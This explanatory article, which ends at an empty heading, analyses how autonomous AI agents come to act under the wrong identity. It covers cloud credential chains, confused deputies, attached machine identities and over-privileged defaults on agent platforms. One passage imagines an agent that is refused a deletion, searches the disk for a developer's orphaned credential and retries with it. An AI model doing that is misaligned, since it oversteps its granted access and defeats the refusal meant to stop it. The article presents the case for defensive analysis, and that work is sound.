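# How autonomous agents come to act under the wrong identity: ambient credentials, confused deputies and safeguards

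## Principals, credentials and three ways an agent can act as the wrong one

An AI agent acts under the wrong identity when a service carries out its request with the permissions of a person, machine or project that nobody meant the agent to use. In a related failure, the agent has the right identity but acts for someone who has no claim to its permissions. The action may be ordinary, such as deleting a file or reading a table. The problem is whose authority allowed it and whose name appears in the log. Computer scientists encountered both failures in file systems and compilers long before language models, and much of their vocabulary still applies.

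### What a service checks

A principal is a person, service or machine to which a system attaches permissions and attributes actions. Cloud platforms distinguish several types. Google Cloud's *IAM principals*, a reference page on identity and access management, lists accounts for human users, service accounts for software and, as a separate type, agent identities, which the platform issues automatically and ties to each agent's lifecycle. A credential is a key, token or certificate that makes a service treat its holder as a given principal. While the principal remains in the platform's records, its credentials are kept in files, in environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts) and in the memory of running programs, and people copy them.

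People often confuse authentication, which establishes which principal is making a request, with authorisation, which determines whether that principal may perform the requested action. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, Amazon's cloud first matches the credential to a principal, then gathers the details of the request, finds the policies that apply, and allows or refuses the request. It refuses requests by default, and an explicit denial in any policy overrides every permission.

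For each request, AWS gathers the operation, the resource, the principal and its policies, some facts about the resource, such as its tags, and some about the circumstances, such as the network address, client software and time. It does not gather the reason for the request. An administrator can therefore write a condition that refuses deletions from an unfamiliar network, but not one that tests the purpose of a deletion. Refusing requests by default does not help either, because it stops only principals that lack the required permission, and the principal an agent adopts by mistake may have many permissions.

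Many services accept bearer tokens, strings that a program sends with its request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for these tokens, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. The server serves the request if the token is valid. The standard has three error codes, for a malformed request, an expired or otherwise invalid token, and a token whose scope is too small. If the wrong program sends a valid token with sufficient scope, the server returns none of these errors. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that bearer tokens and static API keys (fixed secrets that a program sends with each call) do not prove identity.

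Some newer tokens work only for a caller that can also show control of a cryptographic key, which makes a stolen copy much less useful. But this proof does not establish that a language model chose the call for an authorised purpose, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. It is unsettled whether requests should include a statement of purpose. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which sought public comment on a planned NIST project, included the question "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?"

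### What an agent adds

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model receives a task and a list of tools and produces a structured call to one of them. The surrounding program executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call, until the task ends. One of the tools is often a shell, the text interface of an operating system, which lets the agent start nearly any program on the machine. Other tools run elsewhere, and the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, gives agents a uniform way to discover and call them. An agent may also start sub-agents, each of which takes on part of the task.

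In an ordinary program, a developer writes each call in advance and can decide which credential it uses. An agent composes its calls while it runs, often from an instruction that specifies neither an operation nor an identity, such as "triage these tickets", an example from Surapani and colleagues. They note that the party that chooses an action, the user who wanted the task done, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. Sub-agents add another step between the user and the service. The main agent passes on a summary of the task, the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies only the runtime, and the service receives an authentic request that contains no information about the person who started the task.

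This section distinguishes three roles. The intended principal is the identity under which the people responsible meant an action to happen. The effective principal is the identity that the receiving service recognizes and records. The requester is the person or program the agent is acting for. Surapani and colleagues use "principal" more broadly, for any entity whose authority or accountability bears on a call, which makes the requester a principal too. The narrower usage makes it easier to distinguish using the wrong identity from serving the wrong requester.

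### The nightly clean-up

Suppose a company keeps two copies of its systems: production, which customers use, and staging, where engineers test changes. Abandoned storage volumes (virtual disks) build up in staging and cost money. An administrator creates a service account called "staging-cleaner", gives it permission to list and delete volumes only in staging, and puts its credential on a shared machine. Every night at two o'clock, an agent starts on that machine with instructions to delete volumes that no server has used for thirty days. It is an unattended agent, meaning that nobody reviews its actions before they take effect.

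Some months earlier, a developer logged in to the same machine to fix a production fault. Her credential is still there, in a file the agent's processes can read. It is valid, and it allows her to delete production volumes because her job sometimes requires it.

The intended principal is staging-cleaner, and the requester is the team that wrote the instruction. The instruction doesn't determine the effective principal, which isn't settled until the first request goes out. On a platform where the credential also determines which account a request reaches, the wording of the commands offers no protection. "List the volumes unused for thirty days" returns staging's unused volumes under one credential and production's under the other. The production volumes may well include archives kept on purpose, and the deletions that follow would succeed in either account.

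The two credentials are on the same machine, so requests made with either can come from the same network address, through the same client software, at the same hour. A policy condition that checks only these attributes would accept both.

### Three mismatches

The least dramatic way for the clean-up to go wrong is for the agent to use a credential that nobody chose. The agent runs a storage command that doesn't name a credential, so a software library looks in its usual places and finds the developer's. The agent then acts as the developer, though neither it nor anyone else decided that it should. The effective principal differs from the intended one because the environment determined which credential was used.

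An agent can also take up a credential that nobody gave it. Here the agent starts the night correctly, as staging-cleaner, but the service then refuses a deletion, perhaps because of a gap in the permissions. The agent treats the refusal as an obstacle, searches the disk, finds the developer's file and tries again with that credential. NIST warns generally that even an agent with tight limits may find orphaned credentials, which no owner is looking after, and use them to gain privileges. The storage service cannot distinguish this case from the unchosen credential, because in both it receives a valid request under the developer's identity. But an agent needs only to issue an incomplete command to use an unchosen credential, whereas to take one up it must go looking, or at least use something it came across. Preventing the two therefore requires intervening in different places.

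In the remaining mismatch, the agent uses the right credential. A colleague with no permission to delete anything in staging leaves a note in the clean-up queue to ask the agent to remove another team's volume. The agent does so as staging-cleaner, within that account's permissions. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy because it uses its own authority for a requester who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's account of a compiler with this weakness.

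*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition in symbols. Let R be the set of pairs (s, t) such that subject s has permission to access resource t. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for an authenticated user and

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everybody's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and runs the query.

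Taken literally, the condition covers too many cases. Organisations often set up a program so that people can get a limited thing done without holding the underlying permission. A password-reset service, for example, changes records that its users could never edit themselves, and nobody considers it confused. The condition should be that the requester lacks the right to have this particular thing done, which a table of direct permissions may not record. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses a looser definition, in which a deputy is a program that manages authority from several sources and becomes confused when someone manipulates it into using that authority inappropriately. But "manipulates" is too narrow, because the employee in the salary example only asks, without tricking anyone.

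The mismatches can occur together. If the agent picks up the developer's credential and then honours the colleague's note, it has both the wrong principal and an unentitled requester. Not every mismatch is destructive. If the developer's permissions had been identical to staging-cleaner's, the agent would have deleted the same volumes under either identity, and the only damage would be a log that attributes the deletions to her. That still matters to anyone who later has to work out what happened. For this reason, NIST objects to letting agents run under their users' own accounts.

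### Ambient and explicit authority

Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself if the person walking up to it is worthy. With keys, a person has to choose both a door and a key. Opening a file on a Unix system works like the keyless door. The program supplies the file's name but no credential, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under.

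An ambient credential is available to any program in an environment, without anyone naming it or handing it over for the task. When a library picks one up, the agent exercises authority that it never selected. A cloud service receives a credential with each request, so from its side the exchange resembles a key opening a door, even though the agent may not have chosen the key. Miller and colleagues noticed a related gap in this analogy, which usually leaves open whether people choose a key before they look for the door or stand at the door and try every key on the ring. Trying every key is a kind of selection, but it only determines which key fits.

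Authority is explicit when the caller passes it along for a specific purpose. A Unix program can open a file and pass the open file descriptor to another program, which can then use the file without looking up its name. For the nightly agent, the equivalent would be a launcher that supplies a staging-cleaner token and a storage command that uses only that token. This would stop the command from using a credential that no one chose. However, the developer's file would still be on the disk, where an agent with a shell could find it, and the change would not address the colleague's note.

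Ambient authority persists because it is convenient and because of how operating systems identify principals. Miller and colleagues observe that systems based on access lists (records, kept with each resource, of who may use it) group running programs into broad classes such as user accounts, since administrators cannot list every process that starts and stops. All programs in one account therefore share the same permissions, and the operating system treats a coding agent that a developer starts on her laptop as the developer herself. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, write that such an agent, once installed, usually inherits whatever file, credential and network access is already available.

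### Why a person often notices

Permission errors are easier to notice when an agent has too little authority than when it has the wrong authority. Too little authority leads to a refusal, which shows up in the agent's output and may stop the job. If the authority is wrong but sufficient, the request succeeds, which doesn't usually prompt anyone to investigate.

A person doing the clean-up by hand has information about the intended principal that the request does not contain. She remembers which system she meant to log in to, and the console probably displays an account name. If she expects a dozen abandoned volumes and the list shows four hundred, or includes the customer archive, she stops. She may even be surprised that a command worked, because she knows she should not have had the right to run it.

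A language model can pick up some of the same signs. If the list contains a volume called "production-billing", a capable model may well hesitate. But many volumes are labelled only with a string of letters and digits, and the reply to a deletion normally doesn't show which principal made the request. An agent can ask the service which principal it is acting as, but if its developers didn't include that check, it goes on to the next volume.

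The comparison is somewhat generous to people, since it holds best for someone who is doing the work and paying attention to it. It is weaker for someone who only approves an agent's requests, and NIST warns that frequent prompts teach users to click "allow" by reflex. Even an inattentive approver, though, has a chance to look at the list before the agent deletes the volumes. When the agent runs at two in the morning, nobody is there to approve its requests, and whether the storage service authenticates it as staging-cleaner or as the developer may depend on the order in which a library searches for credentials.

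## How cloud libraries choose a credential when the program names none

Most programs reach a cloud service through a library published by the provider, often called an SDK (software development kit). The library turns a function call such as "list the volumes" into a network request and attaches a credential to it. A developer can specify which credential to use. If she doesn't, the library searches a fixed list of places in order, called a credential chain, and uses the first credential it finds. AWS's sample code for Java connects to a database service and specifies only a geographic region. An agent writing a short script may well produce something similar, since it is the least code that works.

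### Six places in the AWS chain

The current Java library tries six sources in order. It first checks Java system properties, which are settings of the running program, and then the environment variables that can hold an access key. Third, it looks for a web identity token, a signed statement from another login system, together with the name of a role. A role is an AWS principal that a program takes on for a limited time, and the library exchanges the token for the role's temporary credentials. Fourth, it reads the profile, or named group of settings, called "default" from `credentials` and `config`, two files that various AWS tools share. Fifth, it tries the credentials of the container, the isolated package in which the program may be running. Finally, it tries the role attached to the virtual machine, whose credentials it gets from a metadata service that the platform offers to code on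 that machine.

The library uses the first source that is fully configured and raises an error if none of the six is. The fourth source requires its own search because a profile can hold a plain key, a single sign-on session, a role to assume, or the name of another program to run to get a credential. The Java library has eight handlers for these possibilities.

Cloud platforms put some of these credentials in place automatically. Amazon's container service sets the variable that leads to the container's credentials, and its Kubernetes service (Kubernetes is a system for running many containers) supplies web identity tokens in a similar way. Other credentials may be left over from older software. Boto3's *Credentials*, the guide to the AWS library for Python, lists eleven places where the library looks for credentials, including the configuration files of its predecessor, Boto2, which it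 still reads for backward compatibility. An agent's script could therefore use a key that someone once saved for a Boto2 script, as long as no earlier place in the list supplies a credential.

### Google's libraries and Google's command line

Google Cloud's chain, Application Default Credentials (ADC), searches only three places. The first is the file whose location is set in the environment variable `GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS`. This file holds either a service account's key or instructions for exchanging an outside identity for a Google token. If the variable isn't set, ADC looks in a fixed location for a file created by the command `gcloud auth application-default login`. That file contains either the login of whoever ran the command or the means to impersonate a service account. If that file doesn't exist, ADC uses the service account attached to the machine or service where the code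 is running.

Google Cloud says the search order does not reflect which credential is best, and it recommends the attached service account for production. If someone leaves a login file on a production machine, the library therefore uses that file instead of the recommended account. By default, tokens from a personal login file have a scope covering all of Google Cloud, so the scope does little to limit what the file's owner can do there.

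Google's command-line tool, gcloud, doesn't use this chain for its own requests. It keeps separate credentials, so a person who wants to use both gcloud and the libraries sets up credentials for each. Two commands run one after the other on the same machine can therefore act as different principals.

Suppose the nightly clean-up ran on Google Cloud. The agent lists the unused disks with gcloud, which is logged in as staging-cleaner, and then writes a Python script to delete them through a client library. The library ignores the gcloud login and uses the ADC file that the developer created months ago, so the deletions are logged under her name. If the script works from the agent's list and she has the right to delete those disks, only the log is wrong. If the script makes its own list, her wider access may let it include disks that staging-cleaner couldn't reach. Checking the active account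 in gcloud wouldn't reveal the problem, because gcloud would show the account it uses for its own commands, not the one the library uses.

### Ten entries in the Azure chain

Azure's chain, `DefaultAzureCredential`, is the longest of the three. Microsoft's *Credential chains in the Azure Identity library for Python* lists ten entries. The first three, for deployed software, are environment variables that describe an application's own principal, then workload identity, and then managed identity, which is Azure's name for an identity attached to a machine or service. Most of the remaining entries are for developers. The library tries the login stored by Visual Studio (on Windows only), then those of Visual Studio Code, the Azure command line, Azure PowerShell and the Azure Developer command line. The ninth entry opens a browser for a person to log in, and is off by default. The tenth uses the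 account logged in to the operating system, if the developer has installed an extra package.

The Azure chain also has a different stopping rule. At each entry, the library tries to get an access token from Microsoft's identity service, and it stops at the first success. In a log Microsoft publishes from an application on a developer's machine, four credentials fail in turn, the Azure command line's login succeeds, and the application acts as the developer from then on. The log records these attempts only because somebody turned on debug logging, which Microsoft warns can output sensitive information.

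### The first-match rule

The three chains have a common form. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the sources in the order in which the library tries them, and let E be the environment, meaning all the variables, files and local services that the library can read. Let c(s, E) be the credential that source s yields in E, or ∅ if it yields none. Then

k = min { i : c(sᵢ, E) ≠ ∅ }

effective principal = the principal to which c(sₖ, E) belongs.

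If no source yields a credential, the library reports an error. If the developer passes a credential directly in code, the library uses it regardless of what the other sources contain.

The library's choice of credential depends only on its list of sources and the environment, not on the task, the requester or the intended principal. On most machines, several people and programs can change the environment.

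If someone adds a credential at a source before sₖ, the effective principal changes at the next search, even though the program hasn't changed. Adding it after sₖ has no immediate effect, so a test that day would reveal no problem. But the added credential is now next in line. If someone later removes the credential at sₖ, the search continues to the next source that yields one. The program reports an error only if no such source exists, so a removal is especially likely to go unnoticed on a machine with many credentials. An administrator who deletes an old key as a security measure may therefore cause the program to run as a principal with more permissions than the key had.

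The search order can also change between library versions. AWS's *Credentials providers*, the guide for the Kotlin library, warns that version 1.4.0 swapped the positions of the web identity token and the profile in the shared files. On a machine that has both, upgrading from an earlier version can change the principal even if the program and the environment stay the same.

AWS and Google try the machine's attached identity last, so a developer's login file on a production machine takes over at once. Azure tries the attached identity before developer logins, so logging in on an Azure machine usually changes nothing that day. The login takes effect only if the machine's managed identity stops yielding tokens. I think Azure's order is better for a server if the attached identity is the intended one, but it makes the eventual failure harder to trace because months may pass between the login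 and its effect.

The search order makes no difference when exactly one source yields a credential, so the result is predictable. Problems start when a second source also yields one, and credentials tend to accumulate on developers' laptops and shared machines.

### When a credential is present but no longer works

In the formula, a source either yields a credential or does not. In practice, a source may hold an expired key or a login that the identity service refuses. The library then either reports an error, which stops the job, or moves on to the next source, which may change the principal.

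Microsoft's library treats a credential as unavailable when it lacks the data to attempt a login, for instance because the environment variables are incomplete, and then tries the next one. If it attempts the login but receives no token, a credential meant for deployed software stops the search with an error, while one meant for developers lets the search continue, whatever the error was. The Python library has worked this way since version 1.14.0. Before that, a failed developer login also stopped the search. Microsoft says this policy lets the library try every developer login on a machine while keeping behaviour in deployment predictable.

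How predictable the choice is depends on whether the library treats a failed credential as a failure or skips it. Microsoft's *Authentication best practices with the Azure Identity library for .NET* describes a hypothetical case in which a security team requires all applications to use managed identity. One application on a virtual machine does so for months. A developer then installs the Azure command line on that machine and logs in without telling the support team. Later, an unrelated configuration change makes the managed identity fail silently. The library skips it, finds the developer's login, and the application continues with the developer's permissions, which may be greater or smaller than its own.

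This is hard to reconcile with the stated policy, under which the chain should have stopped when the library tried a managed identity and failed. The most likely explanation is that the library treated the failure as if no managed identity were available. Microsoft's *Credential chains in the Azure Identity library for .NET* includes a log in which the managed identity service doesn't respond, so the library classes the credential as unavailable and tries the next one. By default, the .NET chain also makes only one short attempt at managed identity, with no retries, to give developers quick feedback. A brief outage might be enough to set off the sequence, at least for a program that starts during it, and an agent that restarts every night repeats the search each time.

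Google's design leaves less room for this. *Application Default Credentials*, a specification for the people who write Google's libraries, sets out the algorithm. Once the library has found a credential file, it checks the credential's type and starts the matching login procedure, or returns an error if the type is unknown. If the file holds a developer's login that has expired, the algorithm provides no way to go back to the machine's attached service account, even if that account is the intended principal and would have worked.

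The AWS documentation is less uniform. For all its libraries, AWS says the search stops at the first "valid" credentials, but it doesn't define "valid". The Java rule is more exact, and the search stops at the first source that finds its configuration. A revoked key in an environment variable is still complete configuration, so on this reading the search stops there, the service refuses the request and the job fails. The JavaScript library also stops at some faulty settings. If a profile refers to another profile that doesn't exist, AWS specifies that the library returns an error instead of trying the next source.

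AWS libraries try to renew temporary credentials when they expire, so a long job can keep running under the same identity, whether right or wrong. A single sign-on session eventually ends, and according to AWS, the JavaScript library then gets an authentication error until a person logs in again. If this happens at two in the morning, that night's clean-up doesn't run, but that is a much smaller problem than a clean-up in the wrong account.

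### The nightly clean-up with two AWS credentials

Suppose the staging-cleaner example runs on AWS. The administrator stores staging-cleaner's keys in the shared `credentials` file, under a profile called "staging". For the nightly job, she sets the environment variable `AWS_PROFILE`, which names the profile AWS tools should use, to "staging". The file the developer left behind is a start-up script that puts the developer's production keys into the environment variables `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` for every job on the machine.

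At two o'clock the agent runs a script that lists unused volumes and specifies no credential. If the script uses the PHP library, whose search order AWS documents in detail, the library first looks for access keys in the environment variables. It finds the developer's keys there and stops searching, so it never reaches the shared files two steps later, where it would have read `AWS_PROFILE`. The library signs the request with the developer's keys, and the service returns the unused volumes of the production account.

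The library uses the production keys, although the job's settings specify staging. An agent that inspects its environment before it starts would find `AWS_PROFILE=staging` and might take this as confirmation that it will use the staging credentials. A cautious engineer could make the same mistake, because the setting is correct but the library chooses a credential before reaching it.

AWS notes that some of its libraries and tools check in a different order, and in this example the order determines which account loses its volumes. Version 3 of the .NET library checks the profile that `AWS_PROFILE` selects before the keys in environment variables, according to AWS's *Credential and profile resolution* for that version, so the same script logic would run as staging-cleaner. Version 4 reverses this order, according to its page of the same title. The table gives the result for six libraries and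 tools.

| AWS library or tool | What it tries first | Principal of the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, version 3 | Keys in environment variables | The developer |
| Python (Boto3) | Keys in environment variables | The developer |
| Kotlin, version 1.4 and later | Keys in environment variables | The developer |
| PowerShell, version 5 | Keys in environment variables | The developer |
| .NET, version 4 | Keys in environment variables | The developer |
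| .NET, version 3 | Profile selected by `AWS_PROFILE` | staging-cleaner |

AWS has put version 3 of the .NET library into maintenance mode and recommends moving to version 4. On this machine, that upgrade would switch the nightly deletions from staging to production. AWS's migration guide would not have alerted the administrator, because it doesn't list the new search order. It lists many other breaking changes, even minor ones such as how the library treats leading slashes in file names, and refers readers to a tracker and several blog posts for the rest.

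The .NET library had already changed its treatment of `AWS_PROFILE` once, having at first ignored it. When AWS decided to honour the variable, Vellozzi's *Using the AWS_PROFILE Environment Variable to Choose a Profile* warned users who had set it to something other than "default" that their applications might start using different credentials. That notice is a good model because it specifies who is affected and how.

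Version 3 gives the right answer here but isn't safe in general, because it also places the "default" profile ahead of the environment variables. If an administrator deliberately gave a job restricted keys through environment variables, a default profile that nobody selected for the job would override them.

The way someone selects a profile can matter as much as the library. For PowerShell, AWS's *Credential and profile resolution* puts a profile named in the command ahead of keys in environment variables, and those keys ahead of `AWS_PROFILE`. If the named profile doesn't exist, the command fails instead of searching further. The AWS command line seems to follow the same principle. An older copy of a test for its underlying library, hosted by the code index Rust Digger, checks that a profile passed in code overrides keys in the environment, and gives `--profile dev` as an example. When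 the developer's keys are in the environment, `--profile staging` selects staging but `AWS_PROFILE=staging` has no effect, though most people would expect the two to be equivalent.

Version 4 of the .NET library is an exception even to this principle. A program can set a profile name in its own configuration, but keys in environment variables override that too. Only credentials that the developer sets directly on the service client take precedence over those keys.

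An ordinary program uses one library, and its developer can learn the order in which that library looks for credentials. An agent may write a Python script for one task and use a PowerShell command for the next, or mix the two in one task. The identity it acts under can then depend on which language it chose, and I know of no task description that would specify the language.

### The case for and against automatic lookup

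Credential chains are useful because, as Google Cloud explains, the same code can run in development and in production without any change to how it authenticates. The library finds a developer's own login when she tests a program on her laptop, and the identity of the machine or container when she deploys it. Microsoft points out that without a chain, she would have to write code that works out where it is running and picks a matching credential.

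Specifying a credential explicitly could also be less secure than automatic lookup, because the simplest way to do it is to paste a key into the program, which Boto3's guide advises against. The code can instead refer to a profile or a managed identity by name, but a hurried developer may not bother. AWS's *Accessing credentials and profiles in an application* calls automatic lookup the preferred method for .NET programs.

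Microsoft has grown more cautious about `DefaultAzureCredential`. Microsoft (2020) listed it among three best practices for web applications. The current reference for the .NET library, Microsoft's *Azure.Identity Namespace*, describes it as a way to simplify authentication during development and advises using something else in production. Microsoft's best-practice guide says this is because the credential the chain will use "can't be guaranteed ahead of time". The guide also warns that someone could add or change environment variables for a whole machine and so alter the chain for every application on it. It recommends that developers replace the chain with one specific credential when they deploy.

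AWS's *Set credentials in Node.js* gives a similar warning about relying on more than one credential source: "You can change the permissions under which your code runs without realizing". This advice is slightly at odds with a default that checks half a dozen or more sources.

Microsoft lists resilience as a benefit of a chain because the library can fall back to another credential when one fails, but the same fallback causes the trouble in its hypothetical case. Whether fallback helps depends on whose credentials are in the chain. On a developer's own laptop, the logins in Visual Studio Code, the command line and PowerShell probably all belong to her. If one has expired and the library uses another, she avoids an interruption and the principal stays the same. On a server, the next credential probably belongs to someone else, so the program keeps running under a different identity.

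Automatic lookup is harder to justify for agents because a coding agent on a laptop may do development work and deploy to production in the same session, with access to the credentials for both. A person who wrote a program could also learn over many runs which credential it picks up, whereas an agent's script may run only once.

Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft toolkit for building applications on language models, used to fall back on `DefaultAzureCredential` when a developer supplied no credential for an Azure service. Microsoft's *Azure Authentication Changes in Semantic Kernel Python* (2025) announced that version 1.36.0 would remove the fallback to encourage more secure and explicit authentication. Programs that relied on it may stop with an error after the update. This is inconvenient for developers, but they are there when the error appears and can fix it.

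Automatic lookup remains reasonable where the environment holds only one credential, as in a new container that has just its attached identity. All three chains then select that identity, and whether it is the right one depends on who attached it and what else runs under it.

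## Identities that come with the machine or the parent process

A virtual machine with no credential file can still delete a company's data, because the cloud platform assigns the machine a principal and supplies tokens for it on request. A program can also inherit its identity from the program that started it, as a coding agent does when a developer launches it from her terminal. Deleting every stray key from the disk does not remove either source of authority.

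### How a machine gets its tokens

On Google Cloud, an administrator attaches a service account to a virtual machine. A program on the machine that needs a token sends a web request to the metadata server, at an address that works only from inside the machine. The request carries a fixed header but no password, because the platform identifies the machine that sent it. In Google Cloud's sample response, the server returns a bearer token that expires in 3,599 seconds, just under an hour. When the program sends this token to another service, such as storage, that service treats the program as the machine's service account.

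The metadata server reuses each token until five minutes before it expires and then issues a new one. The short lifetime limits how long a stolen token can be used, but it doesn't stop a long job that runs under the wrong identity.

Few programs make this request themselves. Google's client libraries make it when they find no credential elsewhere, and the preinstalled gcloud tool uses the attached account without a login. An agent that runs a gcloud command on a new machine therefore acts as the machine's account, even though the agent has never handled a credential.

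The identity can also work outside the cloud that issued it. Workload identity federation (WIF) lets one service accept identities that another has issued. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* explains how a program on a Google machine can request a signed statement of the attached account's identity and use it instead of an API key to reach Anthropic's models. An administrator who reviews only the account's roles in Google Cloud would miss what it is allowed to do at other companies.

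### One account for every task on the machine

A Google Cloud virtual machine can have only one service account attached, although many machines can share the same account. Any program on the machine that requests a token from the metadata server normally gets that account's authority, whatever the program is for.

Suppose the administrator moves the nightly clean-up to a new virtual machine, attaches staging-cleaner and leaves no other credentials there. The agent now acts as the intended principal whichever programming language it chooses. Some months later, a colleague adds a backup job that has to delete old volumes in production, so he gives staging-cleaner permission to do that. On Google Cloud, a command can specify a project separately from the credential. If the clean-up agent specifies the production project by mistake, the service now carries out a deletion it would previously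 have refused.

Strictly speaking, the agent still has the right identity, and the log shows the expected name. Only the account's permissions have changed, for the sake of another job. Let N(t) be the set of permissions that task t needs. If an account serves tasks t₁, …, tₘ, its permissions P must satisfy

P ⊇ N(t₁) ∪ … ∪ N(tₘ).

While the agent performs one task, it also holds permissions that the task doesn't need. Each task someone adds to the machine can increase the number of unneeded permissions the agent holds during all the others.

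Giving each job its own machine or container removes the surplus permissions that come from sharing, and for an ordinary program that may be enough. Limiting permissions is harder for an agent whose requests change from day to day, because nobody knows in advance which permissions, N(t), each task will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that an agent may discover new subgoals as it works, so a permission set large enough for all its tasks will often be too large for any one of them. A smaller set would interrupt the agent with refusals. When the agent runs unattended, nobody is there to resolve them, which gives the administrator a reason to grant extra permissions beforehand.

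### Tokens inside Kubernetes containers

Kubernetes runs containers in small groups called pods, and every pod has a Kubernetes service account. If the pod's configuration doesn't specify one, Kubernetes uses the account called "default" in the pod's namespace, a named division of the cluster. Kubernetes then puts a token for the account into a file inside each container, unless the configuration turns this off. In current versions the token lasts about an hour, and Kubernetes replaces it before it expires.

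This token is for the cluster's own control interface, which programs use to list, start and delete pods. On a cluster with role-based access control, the default account can do almost nothing there until somebody grants it a role. The danger is that when a monitoring tool fails for lack of permission, an engineer may quickly fix it by giving the missing role to "default". Every pod in the namespace that uses this account then gets the role too, including an agent that someone deploys a year later.

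The container may have a cloud identity as well. On Google's Kubernetes service, an administrator can link a pod to an identity in Google Cloud, and the metadata server then issues tokens for that identity. An agent in the pod uses its Kubernetes identity to delete a pod and its Google Cloud identity to delete a storage bucket. Without such a link, a container can often get the token of the machine it runs on, which unrelated containers may also use.

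### What a default account may do

When someone enables certain Google Cloud services, such as the one for virtual machines, Google creates a default service account. According to Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage*, the account automatically receives the Editor role on the project unless an administrator has blocked the grant. That role permits changes to most of the project's resources. Google strongly recommends blocking the automatic grant and advises against giving the role to any principal in production.

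Google blocks the grant from the start in organisations created since May 2024, but accounts that already have the role keep it, so older projects are more likely to have an over-privileged default account. They may also hold the most data. The scopes set on a machine can still limit its tokens. If they allow only reading from storage, a program cannot delete files there with the machine's token, even if the account is an Editor.

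The platforms differ in what happens when nobody chooses an identity. A new AWS virtual machine has no role until someone attaches one, so a program without any other credential gets an error. An ordinary Kubernetes pod gets an identity with very few rights. Under Google's older default, the program gets an identity that can change most of the project. Google's default made it easier for new customers to get started, while the other two make mistakes easier to notice.

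### The Capital One breach

Attached identities had caused serious harm before anyone deployed language-model agents. In July 2019 the US bank Capital One disclosed that an intruder had obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank ran a firewall for its web applications on AWS. Because of a configuration error, the intruder could use the firewall to obtain temporary credentials for the firewall's role from the metadata service. The role had permission to list and read the bank's storage, so the storage service accepted the intruder's requests.

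A firewall that filters web traffic has little need to read credit card applications. If its role had lacked that permission, the same configuration error would have exposed far less. The intruder could use the excessive authority the bank had given the firewall by making requests from it, without a stored key.

AWS released a second version of its metadata service in November 2019. In the first version, a program could get the role's credentials with one simple request. In the second, it must first get a session token with a different type of request, then present that token when it asks for the credentials. An attacker who tricks a web server into forwarding a request can usually control only the request's address, so the token requirement stops many such attempts.

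The change does not restrict programs running normally on the machine. AWS's libraries complete both steps automatically, so an agent that uses one still receives the machine's identity. AWS also left the old version available, and administrators of existing machines had to turn that version off themselves.

### Default identities on agent platforms

Google and Amazon now offer managed platforms that run a customer's agent on machines the customer never sees. This saves work, but it can leave developers unsure which identity their agent has. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer posting as oumaima described deploying an agent that the platform wouldn't let call another service, and asked how to verify which identity the agent was running under. One reply advised contacting support, and another suggested an account that probably needed the permission.

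That account was a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its products can access a customer's resources. Google Cloud's *Service agents* explains that Google automatically grants each one its role on the customer's project when creating it. *Double Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the service agent behind Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's platform for running agents. The researchers deployed their own agent and found that its default identity could read all the data in the project's storage buckets.

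Google responded by documenting more explicitly which accounts the platform uses and recommending that customers replace the default account with a dedicated service account. It has also changed the deployment process since the test. XM Cyber, another security company, reported separately that a user with few permissions could take over service agents on the same platform. Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

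At Amazon, the excessive permissions came from a setup tool. The starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's agent platform, can create an agent's role automatically. Unit 42 found that these roles granted permissions across the whole AWS account. One agent's role let it read the stored memories of every other agent in the account, start those agents and download their software. Unit 42 reported this in November 2025. AWS agreed that the roles did not follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to the documentation.

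Neither investigation showed that anyone had misused these permissions. The researchers assumed that an attacker controls an agent, and their employers sell protection against such attackers. But the responses from AWS and Google support the main finding about AWS's roles and, less directly, the one about Google's service agent.

An agent could also misuse some of these permissions by mistake. If a developer asks an agent on Google's platform to summarise "the customer files", and the default identity can read every bucket, the agent may well include another team's files. The storage permissions that Unit 42 listed allowed only reading, so the likely harm is disclosure rather than deletion. On AWS, an agent can read another agent's memory only with that memory's identifier, which makes an accident less likely.

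AgentCore can also give one agent two identities. Its code interpreter, a separate environment in which an agent can run programs, may have a role of its own. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, a guide for security analysts, notes that all code in the interpreter runs under the role attached when the interpreter was created. The same script may therefore fail in the agent's own runtime and succeed in the interpreter. An agent trying to finish a task could see this as an ordinary technical difference between the two environments.

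Google now offers a narrower alternative. In Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, each agent has its own principal, which can initially use the platform's models and reach the agent's own logs, sessions and memories. The principal's tokens work only from the agent's intended runtime. Google Cloud notes that, unlike service accounts, agent identities are not shared by several workloads by default, and other principals can't impersonate them. Google's sample code prints the effective identity at deployment, which would have answered the forum question.

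The developer has to request this identity when creating the agent. Otherwise the agent uses a service agent or an ordinary service account. An administrator can also grant a role to every agent in a project or organisation with one command. Google suggests this for basic permissions such as logging, but the same command could grant access to data. Because the identity is assigned per agent rather than per task, an agent that summarises tickets in the morning and deletes volumes at night holds the delete permission all day.

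### What a child process receives

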